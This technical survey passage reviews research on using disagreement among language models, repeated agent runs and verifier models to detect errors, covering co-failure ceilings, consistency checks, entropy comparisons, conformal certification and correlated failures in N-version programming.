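Builders often respond to disagreement with a vote, or with a router, which chooses the model that should answer each question. Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that both have the same accuracy ceiling, 1 − β, where β is the co-failure rate, the share of cases on which every predictor in the pool is wrong. Any rule that picks one of the predictors' answers will be wrong on those cases. A perfect rule would be right on all the others, because at least one predictor has the right answer.

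With two yes/no predictors, β is the false-agreement rate. At ρ = 0.36, A alone is right on 95% of the decisions, and no router can exceed 97.1%. The possible gain of 2.1 points comes from the 21 errors by A per 1,000 decisions that disagreement exposes. To achieve all of it, the router would have to pick the correct predictor in each of the 93 flagged cases. Picking at random would give 92.5% accuracy, which is worse than always using A.

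The ceiling does not apply to a rule that can produce an answer no member gave, such as averaging several numbers or having an LLM write a new answer from several drafts. It also does not apply if a flagged case goes to a better check, such as a quantum calculation.

The error rates and the correlation determine β for two predictors. Chen proves that they do not for three or more, using three predictors that are each wrong half the time. Any two of them are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, as they would be if their errors were independent. The table gives two arrangements that fit this description, with the fully independent case between them. When only one or two predictors are wrong, each predictor is equally likely to be among them.

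| Share of questions on which | β = 0 | β = 1/8 (full independence) | β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none is wrong | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| exactly one is wrong | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| exactly two are wrong | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| all three are wrong | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

In the left column, each predictor belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so it is wrong on two thirds of 3/4, or half the questions. Each pair is wrong together on one third of 3/4, or a quarter. In the right column, each predictor is wrong alone on a quarter of the questions and with both others on another quarter, so it is also wrong on half. Two predictors are wrong together only when all three are, which happens on a quarter of the questions. Every pairwise correlation is zero in all three columns, but β ranges from 0 to 1/4.

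If these are yes/no questions, the three predictors are unanimous on a quarter of them in every column. Those unanimous answers are all correct in the left column and all wrong in the right column. Majority voting is correct on only a quarter of the questions in the left column, where the ceiling is 100%, but on three quarters in the right column, which is the ceiling there. A low co-failure rate leaves room for improvement, but a simple vote may not achieve it.

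The same gap exists for more accurate predictors. If three predictors are each wrong on 10% of cases, and each pair is wrong together on 2%, all three could be wrong together on between 0% and 2% of cases.

The problem gets worse in larger pools if there are some questions that every model gets wrong. Suppose all models fail on 5% of questions and fail independently on 10% of the rest. Two models are then both wrong on about 6% of questions, and 20 models are all wrong on about 5%. A standard forecast of this all-wrong rate, based on pairwise correlations, would fall towards zero as the pool grows. On one set of mathematics problems, Chen found that the actual rate was about 2.5 times the rate forecast this way.

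The direct way to estimate β is to grade every model on the same sample of questions and count the questions that all of them fail. If they all fail 10 of 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for β runs from 2.4% to 9%, so a vote or router is unlikely to exceed 97.6%. If the best single model already gets 96%, the gain is at most about 1.6 points, and a buyer can decide whether that is worth the cost before building anything. The estimate holds only for questions like those in the sample.

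### Asking about a claim and its opposite

Grading requires the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each predictor about both separately. In the running example, a pair would be "K₃OBr lies above the hull" and "K₃OBr does not lie above the hull".

A predictor that accepts both claims contradicts itself and must be wrong about one of them. A predictor that accepts only the false claim is just as wrong, but it is consistent. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip. Every acceptance of a false claim is either a contradiction or a flip, so two predictors can both accept a false claim in four ways:

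1. Both accept both claims.
2. A accepts both and B flips.
3. A flips and B accepts both.
4. Both flip.

Anyone can recognise the first of these without knowing which claim is true. Its rate is the consistency floor, a lower bound on FA. Suppose two predictors judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those 10, those six shared errors are certain without labels, but identifying the other four requires labels.

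No analysis of the predictors' answers alone can find the errors they share. For example, both predictors might accept the claim "K₃OBr lies above the hull" and reject its opposite. They would give these same answers whether they were both right or had both flipped, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. For the same reason, the only upper bound on FA without labels is the share of claim pairs in which both predictors accept at least one claim in common. For two accurate predictors this is nearly all the pairs, so the bound is of little use.

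The floor on shared errors is lowest for consistent predictors, which are the ones people would most like to use. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for a tendency to say yes, the floor was 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text answers from 15 open-weight models, depending on the dataset. For classifiers trained on both claims of each pair, it was as low as 5%. An interatomic potential that returns a single energy can't contradict itself. A value of 1 meV, for example, implies "above the hull" and rules out the opposite claim. The floor for two such potentials is therefore always zero, however many errors they share.

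The method also requires true opposites. "K₃OBr is metastable" and "K₃OBr is not stable" can both be true, even though they may look like opposites, so a predictor that accepts both may have made no mistake.

### Does disagreement add anything to average confidence?

Many predictors give a probability along with an answer. An average probability close to 50% is already a sign that the answer may be wrong, so disagreement is only worth measuring separately if it improves on that sign.

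Entropy measures the doubt in a probability p. The formula is H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p is 0.5. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, whose motivating example is the detection of fake videos, start from an exact identity:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

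Disagreement here means the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several probability distributions differ. The table applies the identity to two detectors that each give the probability that a video is fake. Values are rounded.

| Detectors | Average | Entropy of average | Average member doubt | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
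| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The last two rows show how disagreement can put a review queue in the wrong order. A reviewer who used only disagreement would check the video with scores of 0.99 and 0.70 before the one with two scores of 0.60. But if the average probabilities are accurate, the label "fake" has about a 15% chance of being wrong for the first video and a 40% chance for the second.

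*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) reports a similar effect in deep ensembles, which are groups of neural networks trained separately on the same task. It used the same split to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones with five networks of identical design. At a true-positive rate of 95%, disagreement alone had a false-positive rate of 90% on one set of unfamiliar images, compared with 59% for the entropy of a single network. Each network tended to be unsure about unfamiliar images, and networks that are all unsure can't disagree strongly. Disagreement did best on a set of images that researchers had selected because a network was confident about them.

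*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) studied accuracy instead of warnings. Mixing network designs made ensembles slightly more accurate, but using stronger networks helped far more, even though their predictions were more alike. When Abe and colleagues trained networks to differ from each other, much of the extra disagreement was on images that an ordinary ensemble already classified correctly.

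Bernardino and Aparicio's own contribution is a model of how much the scatter among members can add once the average is known. Each case is equally likely to be real or fake. Each member gives a logit, a score that is positive for "fake" and negative for "real", and further from zero the more confident the member is. The logit has three parts:

- +μ or −μ, depending on the true class
- an error with standard deviation s that all members share on that case
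- private noise, with standard deviation τ₀ in ordinary cases and a larger τ₁ in "shifted" ones

The ensemble averages the logits of its M members and takes the sign as its answer. If the members scatter widely, the case is probably a shifted one, and shifted cases are riskier. But averaging reduces the private noise. The error of the average has variance v = s² + τ²/M, so the difference between ordinary and shifted cases shrinks as M grows, while the shared part s² stays. For any given average logit, knowing which kind of case it is can change the probability of error by at most:

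0.23 × (τ₁² − τ₀²) / (M·s²)

To prove the bound, suppose the average logit lies at a distance r from zero. The probability of error is then 1/(1 + e^(2μr/v)). Its derivative with respect to v never exceeds 0.23/v, so moving from the ordinary variance v₀ to the shifted variance v₁ raises it by at most 0.23·ln(v₁/v₀), which is no more than 0.23·(v₁ − v₀)/v₀. The bound follows because v₁ − v₀ equals (τ₁² − τ₀²)/M and v₀ is at least s².

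Suppose μ = 1, s = 0.5, τ₀ = 0.3, τ₁ = 0.9 and the average logit is 0.5. With three members, the answer is wrong in 2.7% of ordinary cases and 12.8% of shifted ones, so knowing the kind of case is useful. With 30 members, the error rates are 1.9% and 2.6%. The scatter then identifies shifted cases much more reliably, but knowing the kind of case is much less useful because the error rates are so close.

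Bernardino and Aparicio also simulated 40 settings, combining ensembles of 3 to 50 members with five ratios of τ₁ to τ₀, and repeated each setting 200 times. The ensemble's answers stayed fixed, and only the order of the review queue changed. With a budget to review 10% of cases, disagreement alone caught fewer errors than the entropy of the average in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points. The gap was smallest when shifted cases were much noisier and the ensemble was small. At the highest noise ratio, the gap grew from 13 points with three members to 57 with 50. A score that combined the average and the scatter, using the model's own equations, beat entropy by at most 3.7 points.

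The bound does not strictly apply to these simulations because it assumes that the ensemble averages logits, whereas the simulated ensembles averaged probabilities. The two rules can give different answers. For example, logits of 3, 3 and −7 have a negative average, which corresponds to a probability below 0.5, but their individual probabilities average about 0.64. The simulations are best read as separate evidence that supports the same conclusion.

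Both results depend on a model that suits entropy well, in which all members are equally skilled, their private noise is independent once the kind of case is fixed, and all errors follow bell curves centred on zero. In this model, an average close to 50% is a reliable sign of risk. If every case had the same noise, ranking by the average alone would be the best possible strategy. Real predictors can be overconfident, differ in skill, or share a systematic error. If every member is confidently wrong in the same direction, entropy and disagreement are both low, so neither reveals the error. Bernardino and Aparicio tested no trained detectors and do not claim that the bound holds for real ensembles.

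The results also don't show that one model's confidence makes a second predictor unnecessary. The entropy in this comparison is computed from the average of all the members' predictions, so it already includes their disagreement. If one detector gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, each looks safe by itself, and the problem is visible only when their outputs are combined.

Zerhoudi's results for six survey models from four model families seem to show the opposite. Disagreement between the models beat entropy by 0.23 in AUROC at identifying wrong estimates of the differences between countries. But entropy there measures how divided a country's population is, and a model can predict an even split with high confidence. Bernardino and Aparicio's comparison requires probabilities that express uncertainty about the answer itself. Interatomic potentials that return only an energy don't give such probabilities,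 so a second potential for K₃OBr can't be redundant in this sense.

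## How well disagreement predicts errors when the answers are known

Theory sets limits on what disagreement can reveal, but measuring how much it reveals in real systems requires questions with known answers. Researchers compute a disagreement score for each question and check whether wrong answers tend to have higher scores. Some compare repeated runs of one agent, while others compare copies of a model with different prompts, or different models. Repeated runs have the most in common, so they are the most likely to make the same mistakes.

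### Ten runs of one agent

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave a ReAct-style agent 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from two passages. The agent could search ten passages by title, retrieve the text of one, or finish with an answer. Eight of the ten passages were distractors. Mehta ran four models ten times on every question, for a total of 8,000 runs. The temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, was 0.7.

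The ten runs on each question followed an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. In the table, a question is consistent if its runs followed at most two sequences and inconsistent if they followed four or more. In the last column, an error is a question whose most common answer was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy, consistent questions | Accuracy, inconsistent questions | AUROC | Share of errors on consistent questions |
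|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 41% | 0.78 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 65% | 0.71 | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 53% | 0.69 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 60% | 0.62 | 61% |

The AUROC values are probably slightly too high, because Mehta reports the best consistency measure for each model, chosen on the same 200 questions. The best measure was the number of action sequences for Gemini and how widely the final answers varied for the other models.

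Claude was the most accurate and most consistent of the four models, and its errors were the hardest to detect. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the worrying possibility that a better agent makes fewer erratic mistakes, so a larger share of its remaining errors are ones it repeats every time.

Difficulty explains part of the gap in accuracy, since a hard question can make an agent both erratic and wrong. On the 132 questions that the four models found easiest, the gap shrank to 17 percentage points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5, and it vanished for Claude. Unless all the questions are about equally hard, a score that only picks up difficulty is still useful as a warning, because nobody knows in advance how hard a new question is.

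On the 36 hardest questions, models that behaved consistently were still wrong more often than right. In 61 cases a model behaved consistently on one of these questions, and the scoring marked 52 of those cases wrong. About 30% of the 52 were scoring mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the reference had "Pasek & Paul", which leaves about 36 of the 61 wrong. The scoring mistakes also made three of the four models look less accurate on the hard questions where they were consistent than on those where they were inconsistent. With a more forgiving rule for matching answers, all four were 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate on the questions where they were consistent.

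Mehta also found that taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by two points at most. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama from between 74% and 82% to between 87% and 88%, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. The same filter raised Gemini's accuracy only from 72% to 73%, even though Gemini had the highest AUROC. The AUROC was based on comparing the runs' actions, while the filter compared their answers. Gemini's three runs agreed on a wrong answer for about 17% of the questions, so they seem often to have made the same mistake after taking different actions.

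Agreement can also result from the sampling settings. On 20 questions at temperature 0, Claude and Gemini followed essentially one sequence of actions per question, yet 15% of Claude's answers and 25% of Gemini's were wrong. Even at temperature 0.7, Gemini's interface returned identical sequences in more than 99% of runs until Mehta changed a second sampling setting. An operator who sees perfect agreement should first check that the settings allowed the runs to differ.

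Measuring disagreement between runs also requires choosing what counts as the same behaviour. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the order in which an agent calls its tools from the arguments it passes to them, and hypothesises that the order varies much less than the arguments. If two runs call the same energy tool on different crystal structures, a score based only on tool names would treat the runs as identical.

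*GraphACM* (2026) compared the actions of ten runs on household tasks, app use and online shopping. Its score had an average AUROC of 0.81, against 0.77 for the models' stated confidence and 0.73 for the best existing consistency measure. In Mehta's comparison on 100 questions, stated confidence was close to useless, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55 against 0.65 to 0.74 for consistency. The advantage of rerunning an agent over asking for its confidence therefore varies a lot between studies. *GraphACM* also predicts whether an agent succeeds in at least half of its runs at a task, rather than whether a particular run has failed. Its AUROC was lowest on the shopping tasks, where failed runs can also follow similar steps.

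### What a vote count leaves out

Five copies of a model that split three to two give the same vote count whether the two dissenters have found a decisive fact or misread the question. Jiang (2026), in *DiscoUQ*, tried to recover this difference from the copies' reasoning. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B answered 2,750 yes/no and multiple-choice questions, each with its own role, such as devil's advocate or systematic verifier. Whenever the vote was split, the same LLM read all five explanations and rated:

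- how far the majority and minority cited the same evidence
- how much new information the minority brought
- how sound the minority's argument was
- how certain the majority sounded
- how complex the reasoning was
- whether the copies diverged at the start, in the middle or only at the conclusion

A logistic regression then turned the vote count and these ratings into a probability that the majority was right. Jiang fitted it on questions with known answers and tested it on others. A version that needed less computation replaced the ratings with distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings.

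The vote count alone had an average AUROC of 0.770. The embeddings raised it to 0.773 and the ratings to 0.802. Jiang also had an LLM read all five explanations in a single call and give its own answer and confidence. This reached 0.791, so most of the improvement didn't require the regression. On a set of science questions, the ratings did worse than the vote count (0.766 against 0.796).

The ratings helped more with calibration. The predicted probabilities were off by 3.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.4 for the vote count. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects, a system that had to be 95% accurate could answer 66% of the questions with the ratings and 40% with the vote count. Fitting the regression requires labelled questions, but they can come from other benchmarks. When Jiang fitted it on three benchmarks and tested it on the fourth,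 the average AUROC stayed at 0.802.

The method helps little when all five copies agree, which happened on 1,126 of the questions. A vote count can't rank these questions at all. Jiang reports an AUROC of 0.59 for the unanimous questions in one benchmark and attributes it to stated confidence and an earlier analysis of the reasoning. But the main version of the method doesn't use stated confidence, and it gives unanimous questions default ratings, so the source of this weak signal is unclear.

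Adding a different model to the team seemed to make disagreement a better predictor of errors. With Llama-3.1-8B included, the agents disagreed less often on both benchmarks Jiang tried, but the AUROC of the plain vote count rose from 0.65 to 0.68 on one and from 0.80 to 0.88 on the other. The new model also changed some of the majority answers, so the teams with and without it were not predicting exactly the same errors.

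### A second model reads the answer

A second model can check an answer without writing one of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model, the generator, write an answer of T tokens (words or pieces of words). A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer once. At each position t it assigns a probability q_t(w) to every possible token w. If p_t is the probability of the token that the generator actually wrote, then:

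cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t ln p_t)

cross-model entropy = −(1/T) · Σ_t Σ_w q_t(w) · ln q_t(w)

The perplexity is high when the verifier assigns low probability to the generator's tokens, and the entropy is high when the verifier spreads its probability over many possible next tokens.

In their example, Llama-3-8B is asked what year the United States entered the Second World War and answers "1942". The right answer is 1941, and the verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, assigns "1942" a low probability. If the year is a single token, the perplexity is one divided by that probability. The table uses hypothetical probabilities.

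| Verifier's probabilities | Perplexity of "1942" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1941: 95%, 1939: 3%, 1942: 2% | 50 | 0.23 |
| 25% for each of four years, including 1942 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 1942: 95%, 1939: 3%, 1941: 2% | 1.05 | 0.23 |

In the last row the verifier makes the same mistake as the generator, and the mistake can't be detected from either number. The entropy is the same in the first and last rows because, with a one-token answer, it measures only the verifier's uncertainty about the question and doesn't depend on what the generator wrote.

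This may be why perplexity did better on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. Across 15 pairs of models, its mean AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for cross-model entropy and 0.59 for the generator's own entropy. The largest gain came when Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-3-7B. OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing (0.50), while perplexity reached 0.90.

The results were less favourable on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that Gorbett and Jana used both with and without a supporting passage. In 11 of the 29 pairings, the generator's own entropy beat both cross-model scores. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B with the passage available, Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85, while the cross-model perplexity scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

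The 11 pairings include all seven in which the verifier was at most about ten percentage points more accurate than the generator. A verifier that hasn't learned a fact has no good basis for assigning a low probability to a wrong answer, and it may assign a low probability to a correct answer in unfamiliar wording. But on MMLU the gap in accuracy made no clear difference, so a second model of similar ability may be enough for multiple-choice questions but not for recalling facts.

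Gorbett and Jana got still better results with a simpler check, in which the verifier wrote its own answer and they tested whether the two answers matched. The table gives mean AUROC for pairs in which the verifier was more than five points more accurate than the other model, so the MMLU figures differ slightly from those above. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Generator's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Comparing answers |
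|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

Perplexity and entropy are therefore attractive mainly because reading an answer takes much less computation than writing one. On GSM8K, though, they predict errors much less well than comparing answers does. Comparing answers works well there partly because the answers are numbers, and two wrong solutions seldom arrive at the same number. Some verifiers were also so accurate that their answers were almost an answer key. Qwen2.5-7B got 90% of the problems right, while one of the generators it checked got 5%. With such a verifier, it would be better to use its answers and drop the generator.

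The models in this study were small (270 million to 8 billion parameters), and every verifier was at least as accurate as its generator. So the results don't show how well a weaker model could check a stronger one, or whether comparing two of today's best models would reveal errors as often.

### Five models from five companies

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combined repeated answers from one model with answers from others. Similarity here is how close two answers are in meaning, which they computed from embeddings. They define:

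- own spread = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of the other models
- cross-model part = total uncertainty − own spread

Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 with each other and 0.55 with the other models' answers. Its own spread is 0.05, the total is 0.45 and the cross-model part is 0.40. The model is confident in an answer that the other models don't share, and repeated sampling alone would miss the problem. If the model's own answers also had a similarity of only 0.55, the total would still be 0.45 but the cross-model part would be zero, so the cross-model part alone would not show that the model is unsure.

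Hamidieh and colleagues used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company. In MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says this simple choice worked better than more complex ways of selecting models. The team tested the first 100 prompts of each of ten tasks, including question answering, mathematics, translation and summarization. To keep the comparison fair, they used ten answers for each measure, with two from each of the five models for the total and ten from one model for its own spread.

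The total had an AUROC of 0.75 when pooled over all models and tasks, compared with 0.71 for own spread. On a separate set of short factual questions, the total raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest own spread, the cross-model part was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which is the effect the method was meant to have.

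On its own, the cross-model part often predicted errors poorly. Its AUROC was below 0.6 in 27 of the 50 combinations of model and task, and below 0.5 in 11. One cause is that disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. Llama-3.1-8B was the best of the five models at mathematics, so the others often disagreed with it when it was right. The cross-model part had an AUROC of 0.35 for Llama's mathematics answers, and adding it to Llama's own spread lowered the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63.

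The cross-model part worked best on tasks where the five models got the same questions right. When models are good at different questions, one model's right answer is compared with wrong answers from the others, and the disagreement is a false alarm. A more varied group is therefore not always better at exposing errors. Disagreement can also be a false alarm on summaries, because two good ones can differ widely.

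Two of the three largest average gains in AUROC, about 0.14 on conversational questions and 0.13 on translation, depend on very few errors. The models got 91% to 97% of those prompts right, so each AUROC is calculated from three to nine wrong answers and more than 90 right ones. The largest gain, 0.15 on HotpotQA, is based on more errors, 29 to 42 per model, but the benefit to a user was still modest. When the models withheld the 20% of answers with the highest scores, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with the total and 66.2% with own spread. Across the ten tasks, the effect of using the total instead of own spread ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of three.

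### Sorting a queue and approving answers

Many of the scores above have an AUROC near 0.7. For example, in Mehta's results for GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.69 and the most common answer was wrong on 39 of the 200 questions. Mehta's threshold flagged 62 answers, and 22 of them were wrong. A reviewer who checked 62 answers at random would find about 12 errors, so using the score nearly doubles the number of errors found for the same work.

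The other 138 answers included 17 errors. Automatically approving them would give an error rate of 12%, compared with 19.5% for approving every answer. Requiring stricter agreement doesn't solve this. When Mehta accepted GPT-5's answer only if all five runs agreed, accuracy was 90% and more than half the questions went unanswered.

A review queue is useful as long as errors are more common near the top of the ranking, but automatic approval needs the bottom to be almost free of errors. AUROC doesn't measure that directly. For example, if a score ranks 40% of the wrong answers above every right answer and scatters the other 60% at random among the right ones, its AUROC is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the top 80 are all errors, which is excellent for a reviewer. The remaining 920 answers include 120 randomly placed errors, so about 13% of the approved answers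 will be wrong on average, however strict the threshold. False agreements can produce this pattern because a disagreement score can't separate them from right answers.

Whether approval is acceptable also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If GPT-5's threshold caught the same share of errors and flagged the same share of right answers for an agent that is wrong 2% of the time, it would flag about 255 of 1,000 answers and catch 11 of the 20 errors. About 1.2% of the unflagged answers would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for some uses, but it is low mostly because the agent was already accurate.

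### A coverage guarantee from a small labelled sample

None of these scores tells a user how often the approved answers will be right. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, gets such a figure from repeated answers and a small number of human checks. The system answers each question several times, for example ten, and the method ranks the different answers by how often they occur. A person then marks the most common answer as right or wrong for n questions, typically 50 to 100. The reliability level is:

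reliability level = number of questions with a right top answer / (n + 1)

If 94 of 99 top answers are right, the level is 94%. In Mouzouni's tests, GPT-4.1 reached 94.6% on GSM8K, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano reached 66.5% on MMLU.

The method uses conformal prediction, which uses a labelled sample to give a guarantee about new cases. It assumes that the new questions come from the same source as the checked ones, but assumes nothing about how the model makes its errors. Mouzouni describes the level as a lower bound on how often the top answer to a new question will be right. This bound holds on average across possible samples, because dividing by n + 1 instead of n makes the level slightly too low on average, but it may not hold for a particular sample. For example, 94 right out of 99 gives a level of 94%, while the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 89% to 98%.

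A user can instead fix a target in advance, say 95%, and receive a set of answers for each question. The most common answer was right in only 94 of the 99 checked cases, so the method would have to return the two most common answers (assuming the right one came second in at least one of the other five cases). The 95% guarantee would then apply to whether the set contains the right answer. For K₃OBr, a set containing both "stable" and "metastable" could meet the guarantee without showing which is right.

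Even this fails if the right answer never appears among the samples, because the sets contain only sampled answers. Mouzouni reports that the sets contained the right answer in at least 93% of solvable cases in every test. That figure excludes the questions for which the system produced no right answer, which may be the ones a user most needs to know about.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to individual answers. An answer that won ten votes out of ten gets the same 94% as one that won four out of ten. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, more repetitions only make that answer more likely to win the vote. The sample may also stop being representative if the model, tools or type of question changes.

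The guarantee depends little on disagreement. The reliability level is how often the majority answer was right on a labelled sample, so it is close to an ordinary accuracy measurement. Repetition makes the system's answer more stable. The guarantee works because someone checked the answers, as in a random audit of unflagged cases. Despite the title, Mouzouni tested the method only on single questions and answers and leaves longer interactions to future work.

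### From short questions to long runs

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with short answers, while a tool-using agent may take dozens of steps. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked agents at every step of real runs how likely they were to succeed, and compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. They included no disagreement score and present the experiments as a demonstration of how to evaluate such estimates. The results are therefore not a ranking of methods, but they do show that a signal can behave differently from one task to another.

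On HotpotQA, where runs took about three steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates ranked successes and failures better than the step count did. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps, the step count ranked them better than the estimates of both models tested. Failing runs there tend to continue until the limit, so a high step count suggests failure. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates had an AUROC of 0.29, meaning it tended to be more confident in runs that failed.

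The estimates also became too high as the runs went on. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's stated chance of success was on average 12 percentage points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. At the step where it made its first mistake, its average confidence in the action was 86%. Only 10% of the runs with a mistake succeeded.

Disagreement scores should be compared with the same simple baseline. In Mehta's study, questions that took more steps also produced more distinct action sequences, with a correlation of 0.51 across the four models. Mehta doesn't report how well the number of steps alone would have predicted errors, so the step count from a single run may provide part of the signal credited to disagreement.

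Timing is another difficulty, because a warning is most useful before the agent has finished. When Mehta compared only the first two actions of the runs, the AUROC for predicting errors was between 0.49 and 0.60. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that other uncertainty scores also gave little early warning in long research tasks, although they separated failed runs from successful ones near the end. In simulated airline and retail customer service, *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that neither the probability the model assigned to its text nor its stated confidence was enough to identify failed runs.

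The way errors spread may explain this. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a long run typically goes wrong at a single step, and every later step builds on the result. In the thesis proposal *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, Mao (2026) points out that a confident wrong action can return a misleading tool result, which makes the next step look more certain than it should. An average over all the steps could then look reassuring even though one step ruined the run. Many benchmarks can't reveal this. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) could score only whole runs on the customer-service tasks because the benchmark has no labels for individual turns.

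Comparing whole runs is also harder than comparing answers. Two agents can repair the same software fault with different code and a different number of steps, so disagreement between them does not necessarily mean that either is wrong. Mehta ran the four models five times on each of 50 software-repair tasks, and the average run length ranged from about 10 steps for GPT-5 to 82 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order for consistency as on HotpotQA. But Mehta had no record of which tasks each model solved, so this part of the study cannot show whether the variation predicted failure. *GraphACM* is better evidence that consistency can work on interactive tasks, although it needs ten complete runs to produce a result.

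Reruns are not always possible either. Mehta's agent only read from a fixed collection of texts, so one run could not affect the next. An agent that changes a database or sends an email can't safely repeat the task ten times without a separate test environment. Even when reruns are safe, they usually call the same tools, so a tool's error can appear in every run.

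## How often different models make the same mistakes

Rerunning a model can repeat the same error, so builders often check its work with a different model, assuming that the two will fail on different cases. Engineers had already made the same assumption about ordinary software, and an experiment tested it in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system compares the outputs. Some early systems used disagreement as a warning. The Airbus A310's flap controls disconnected if the outputs of their two programs differed by more than a set amount. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if their programs disagreed.

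Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 such programs without discussing the work. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

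Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Writing the programs at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. One Californian program failed on 97 inputs, and a single Virginian program also failed on 94 of them, although chance alone would probably have produced no overlap.

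About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson doubt that the specification caused the shared faults. They suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes individual slips and leaves the misconceptions that people share. If the second explanation is right, then after a validator catches an agent's careless errors, a larger proportion of the remaining errors will be ones that different models share.

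Two programs that fail on the same input may still give different outputs. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of 241 results differed from the reference, so comparing the programs' outputs would have caught some of the joint failures. The experiment covered only one small program, written mostly by students with little work experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

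### Two wrong models, one wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the largest measurement on language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face, and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The last three rows of the table are regression estimates of the change in the rate of matching wrong answers, in percentage points.

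| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if they chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Effect of having the same developer | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Effect of having the same base architecture | – | +7.6 |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate | +13.5 | +5.0 |

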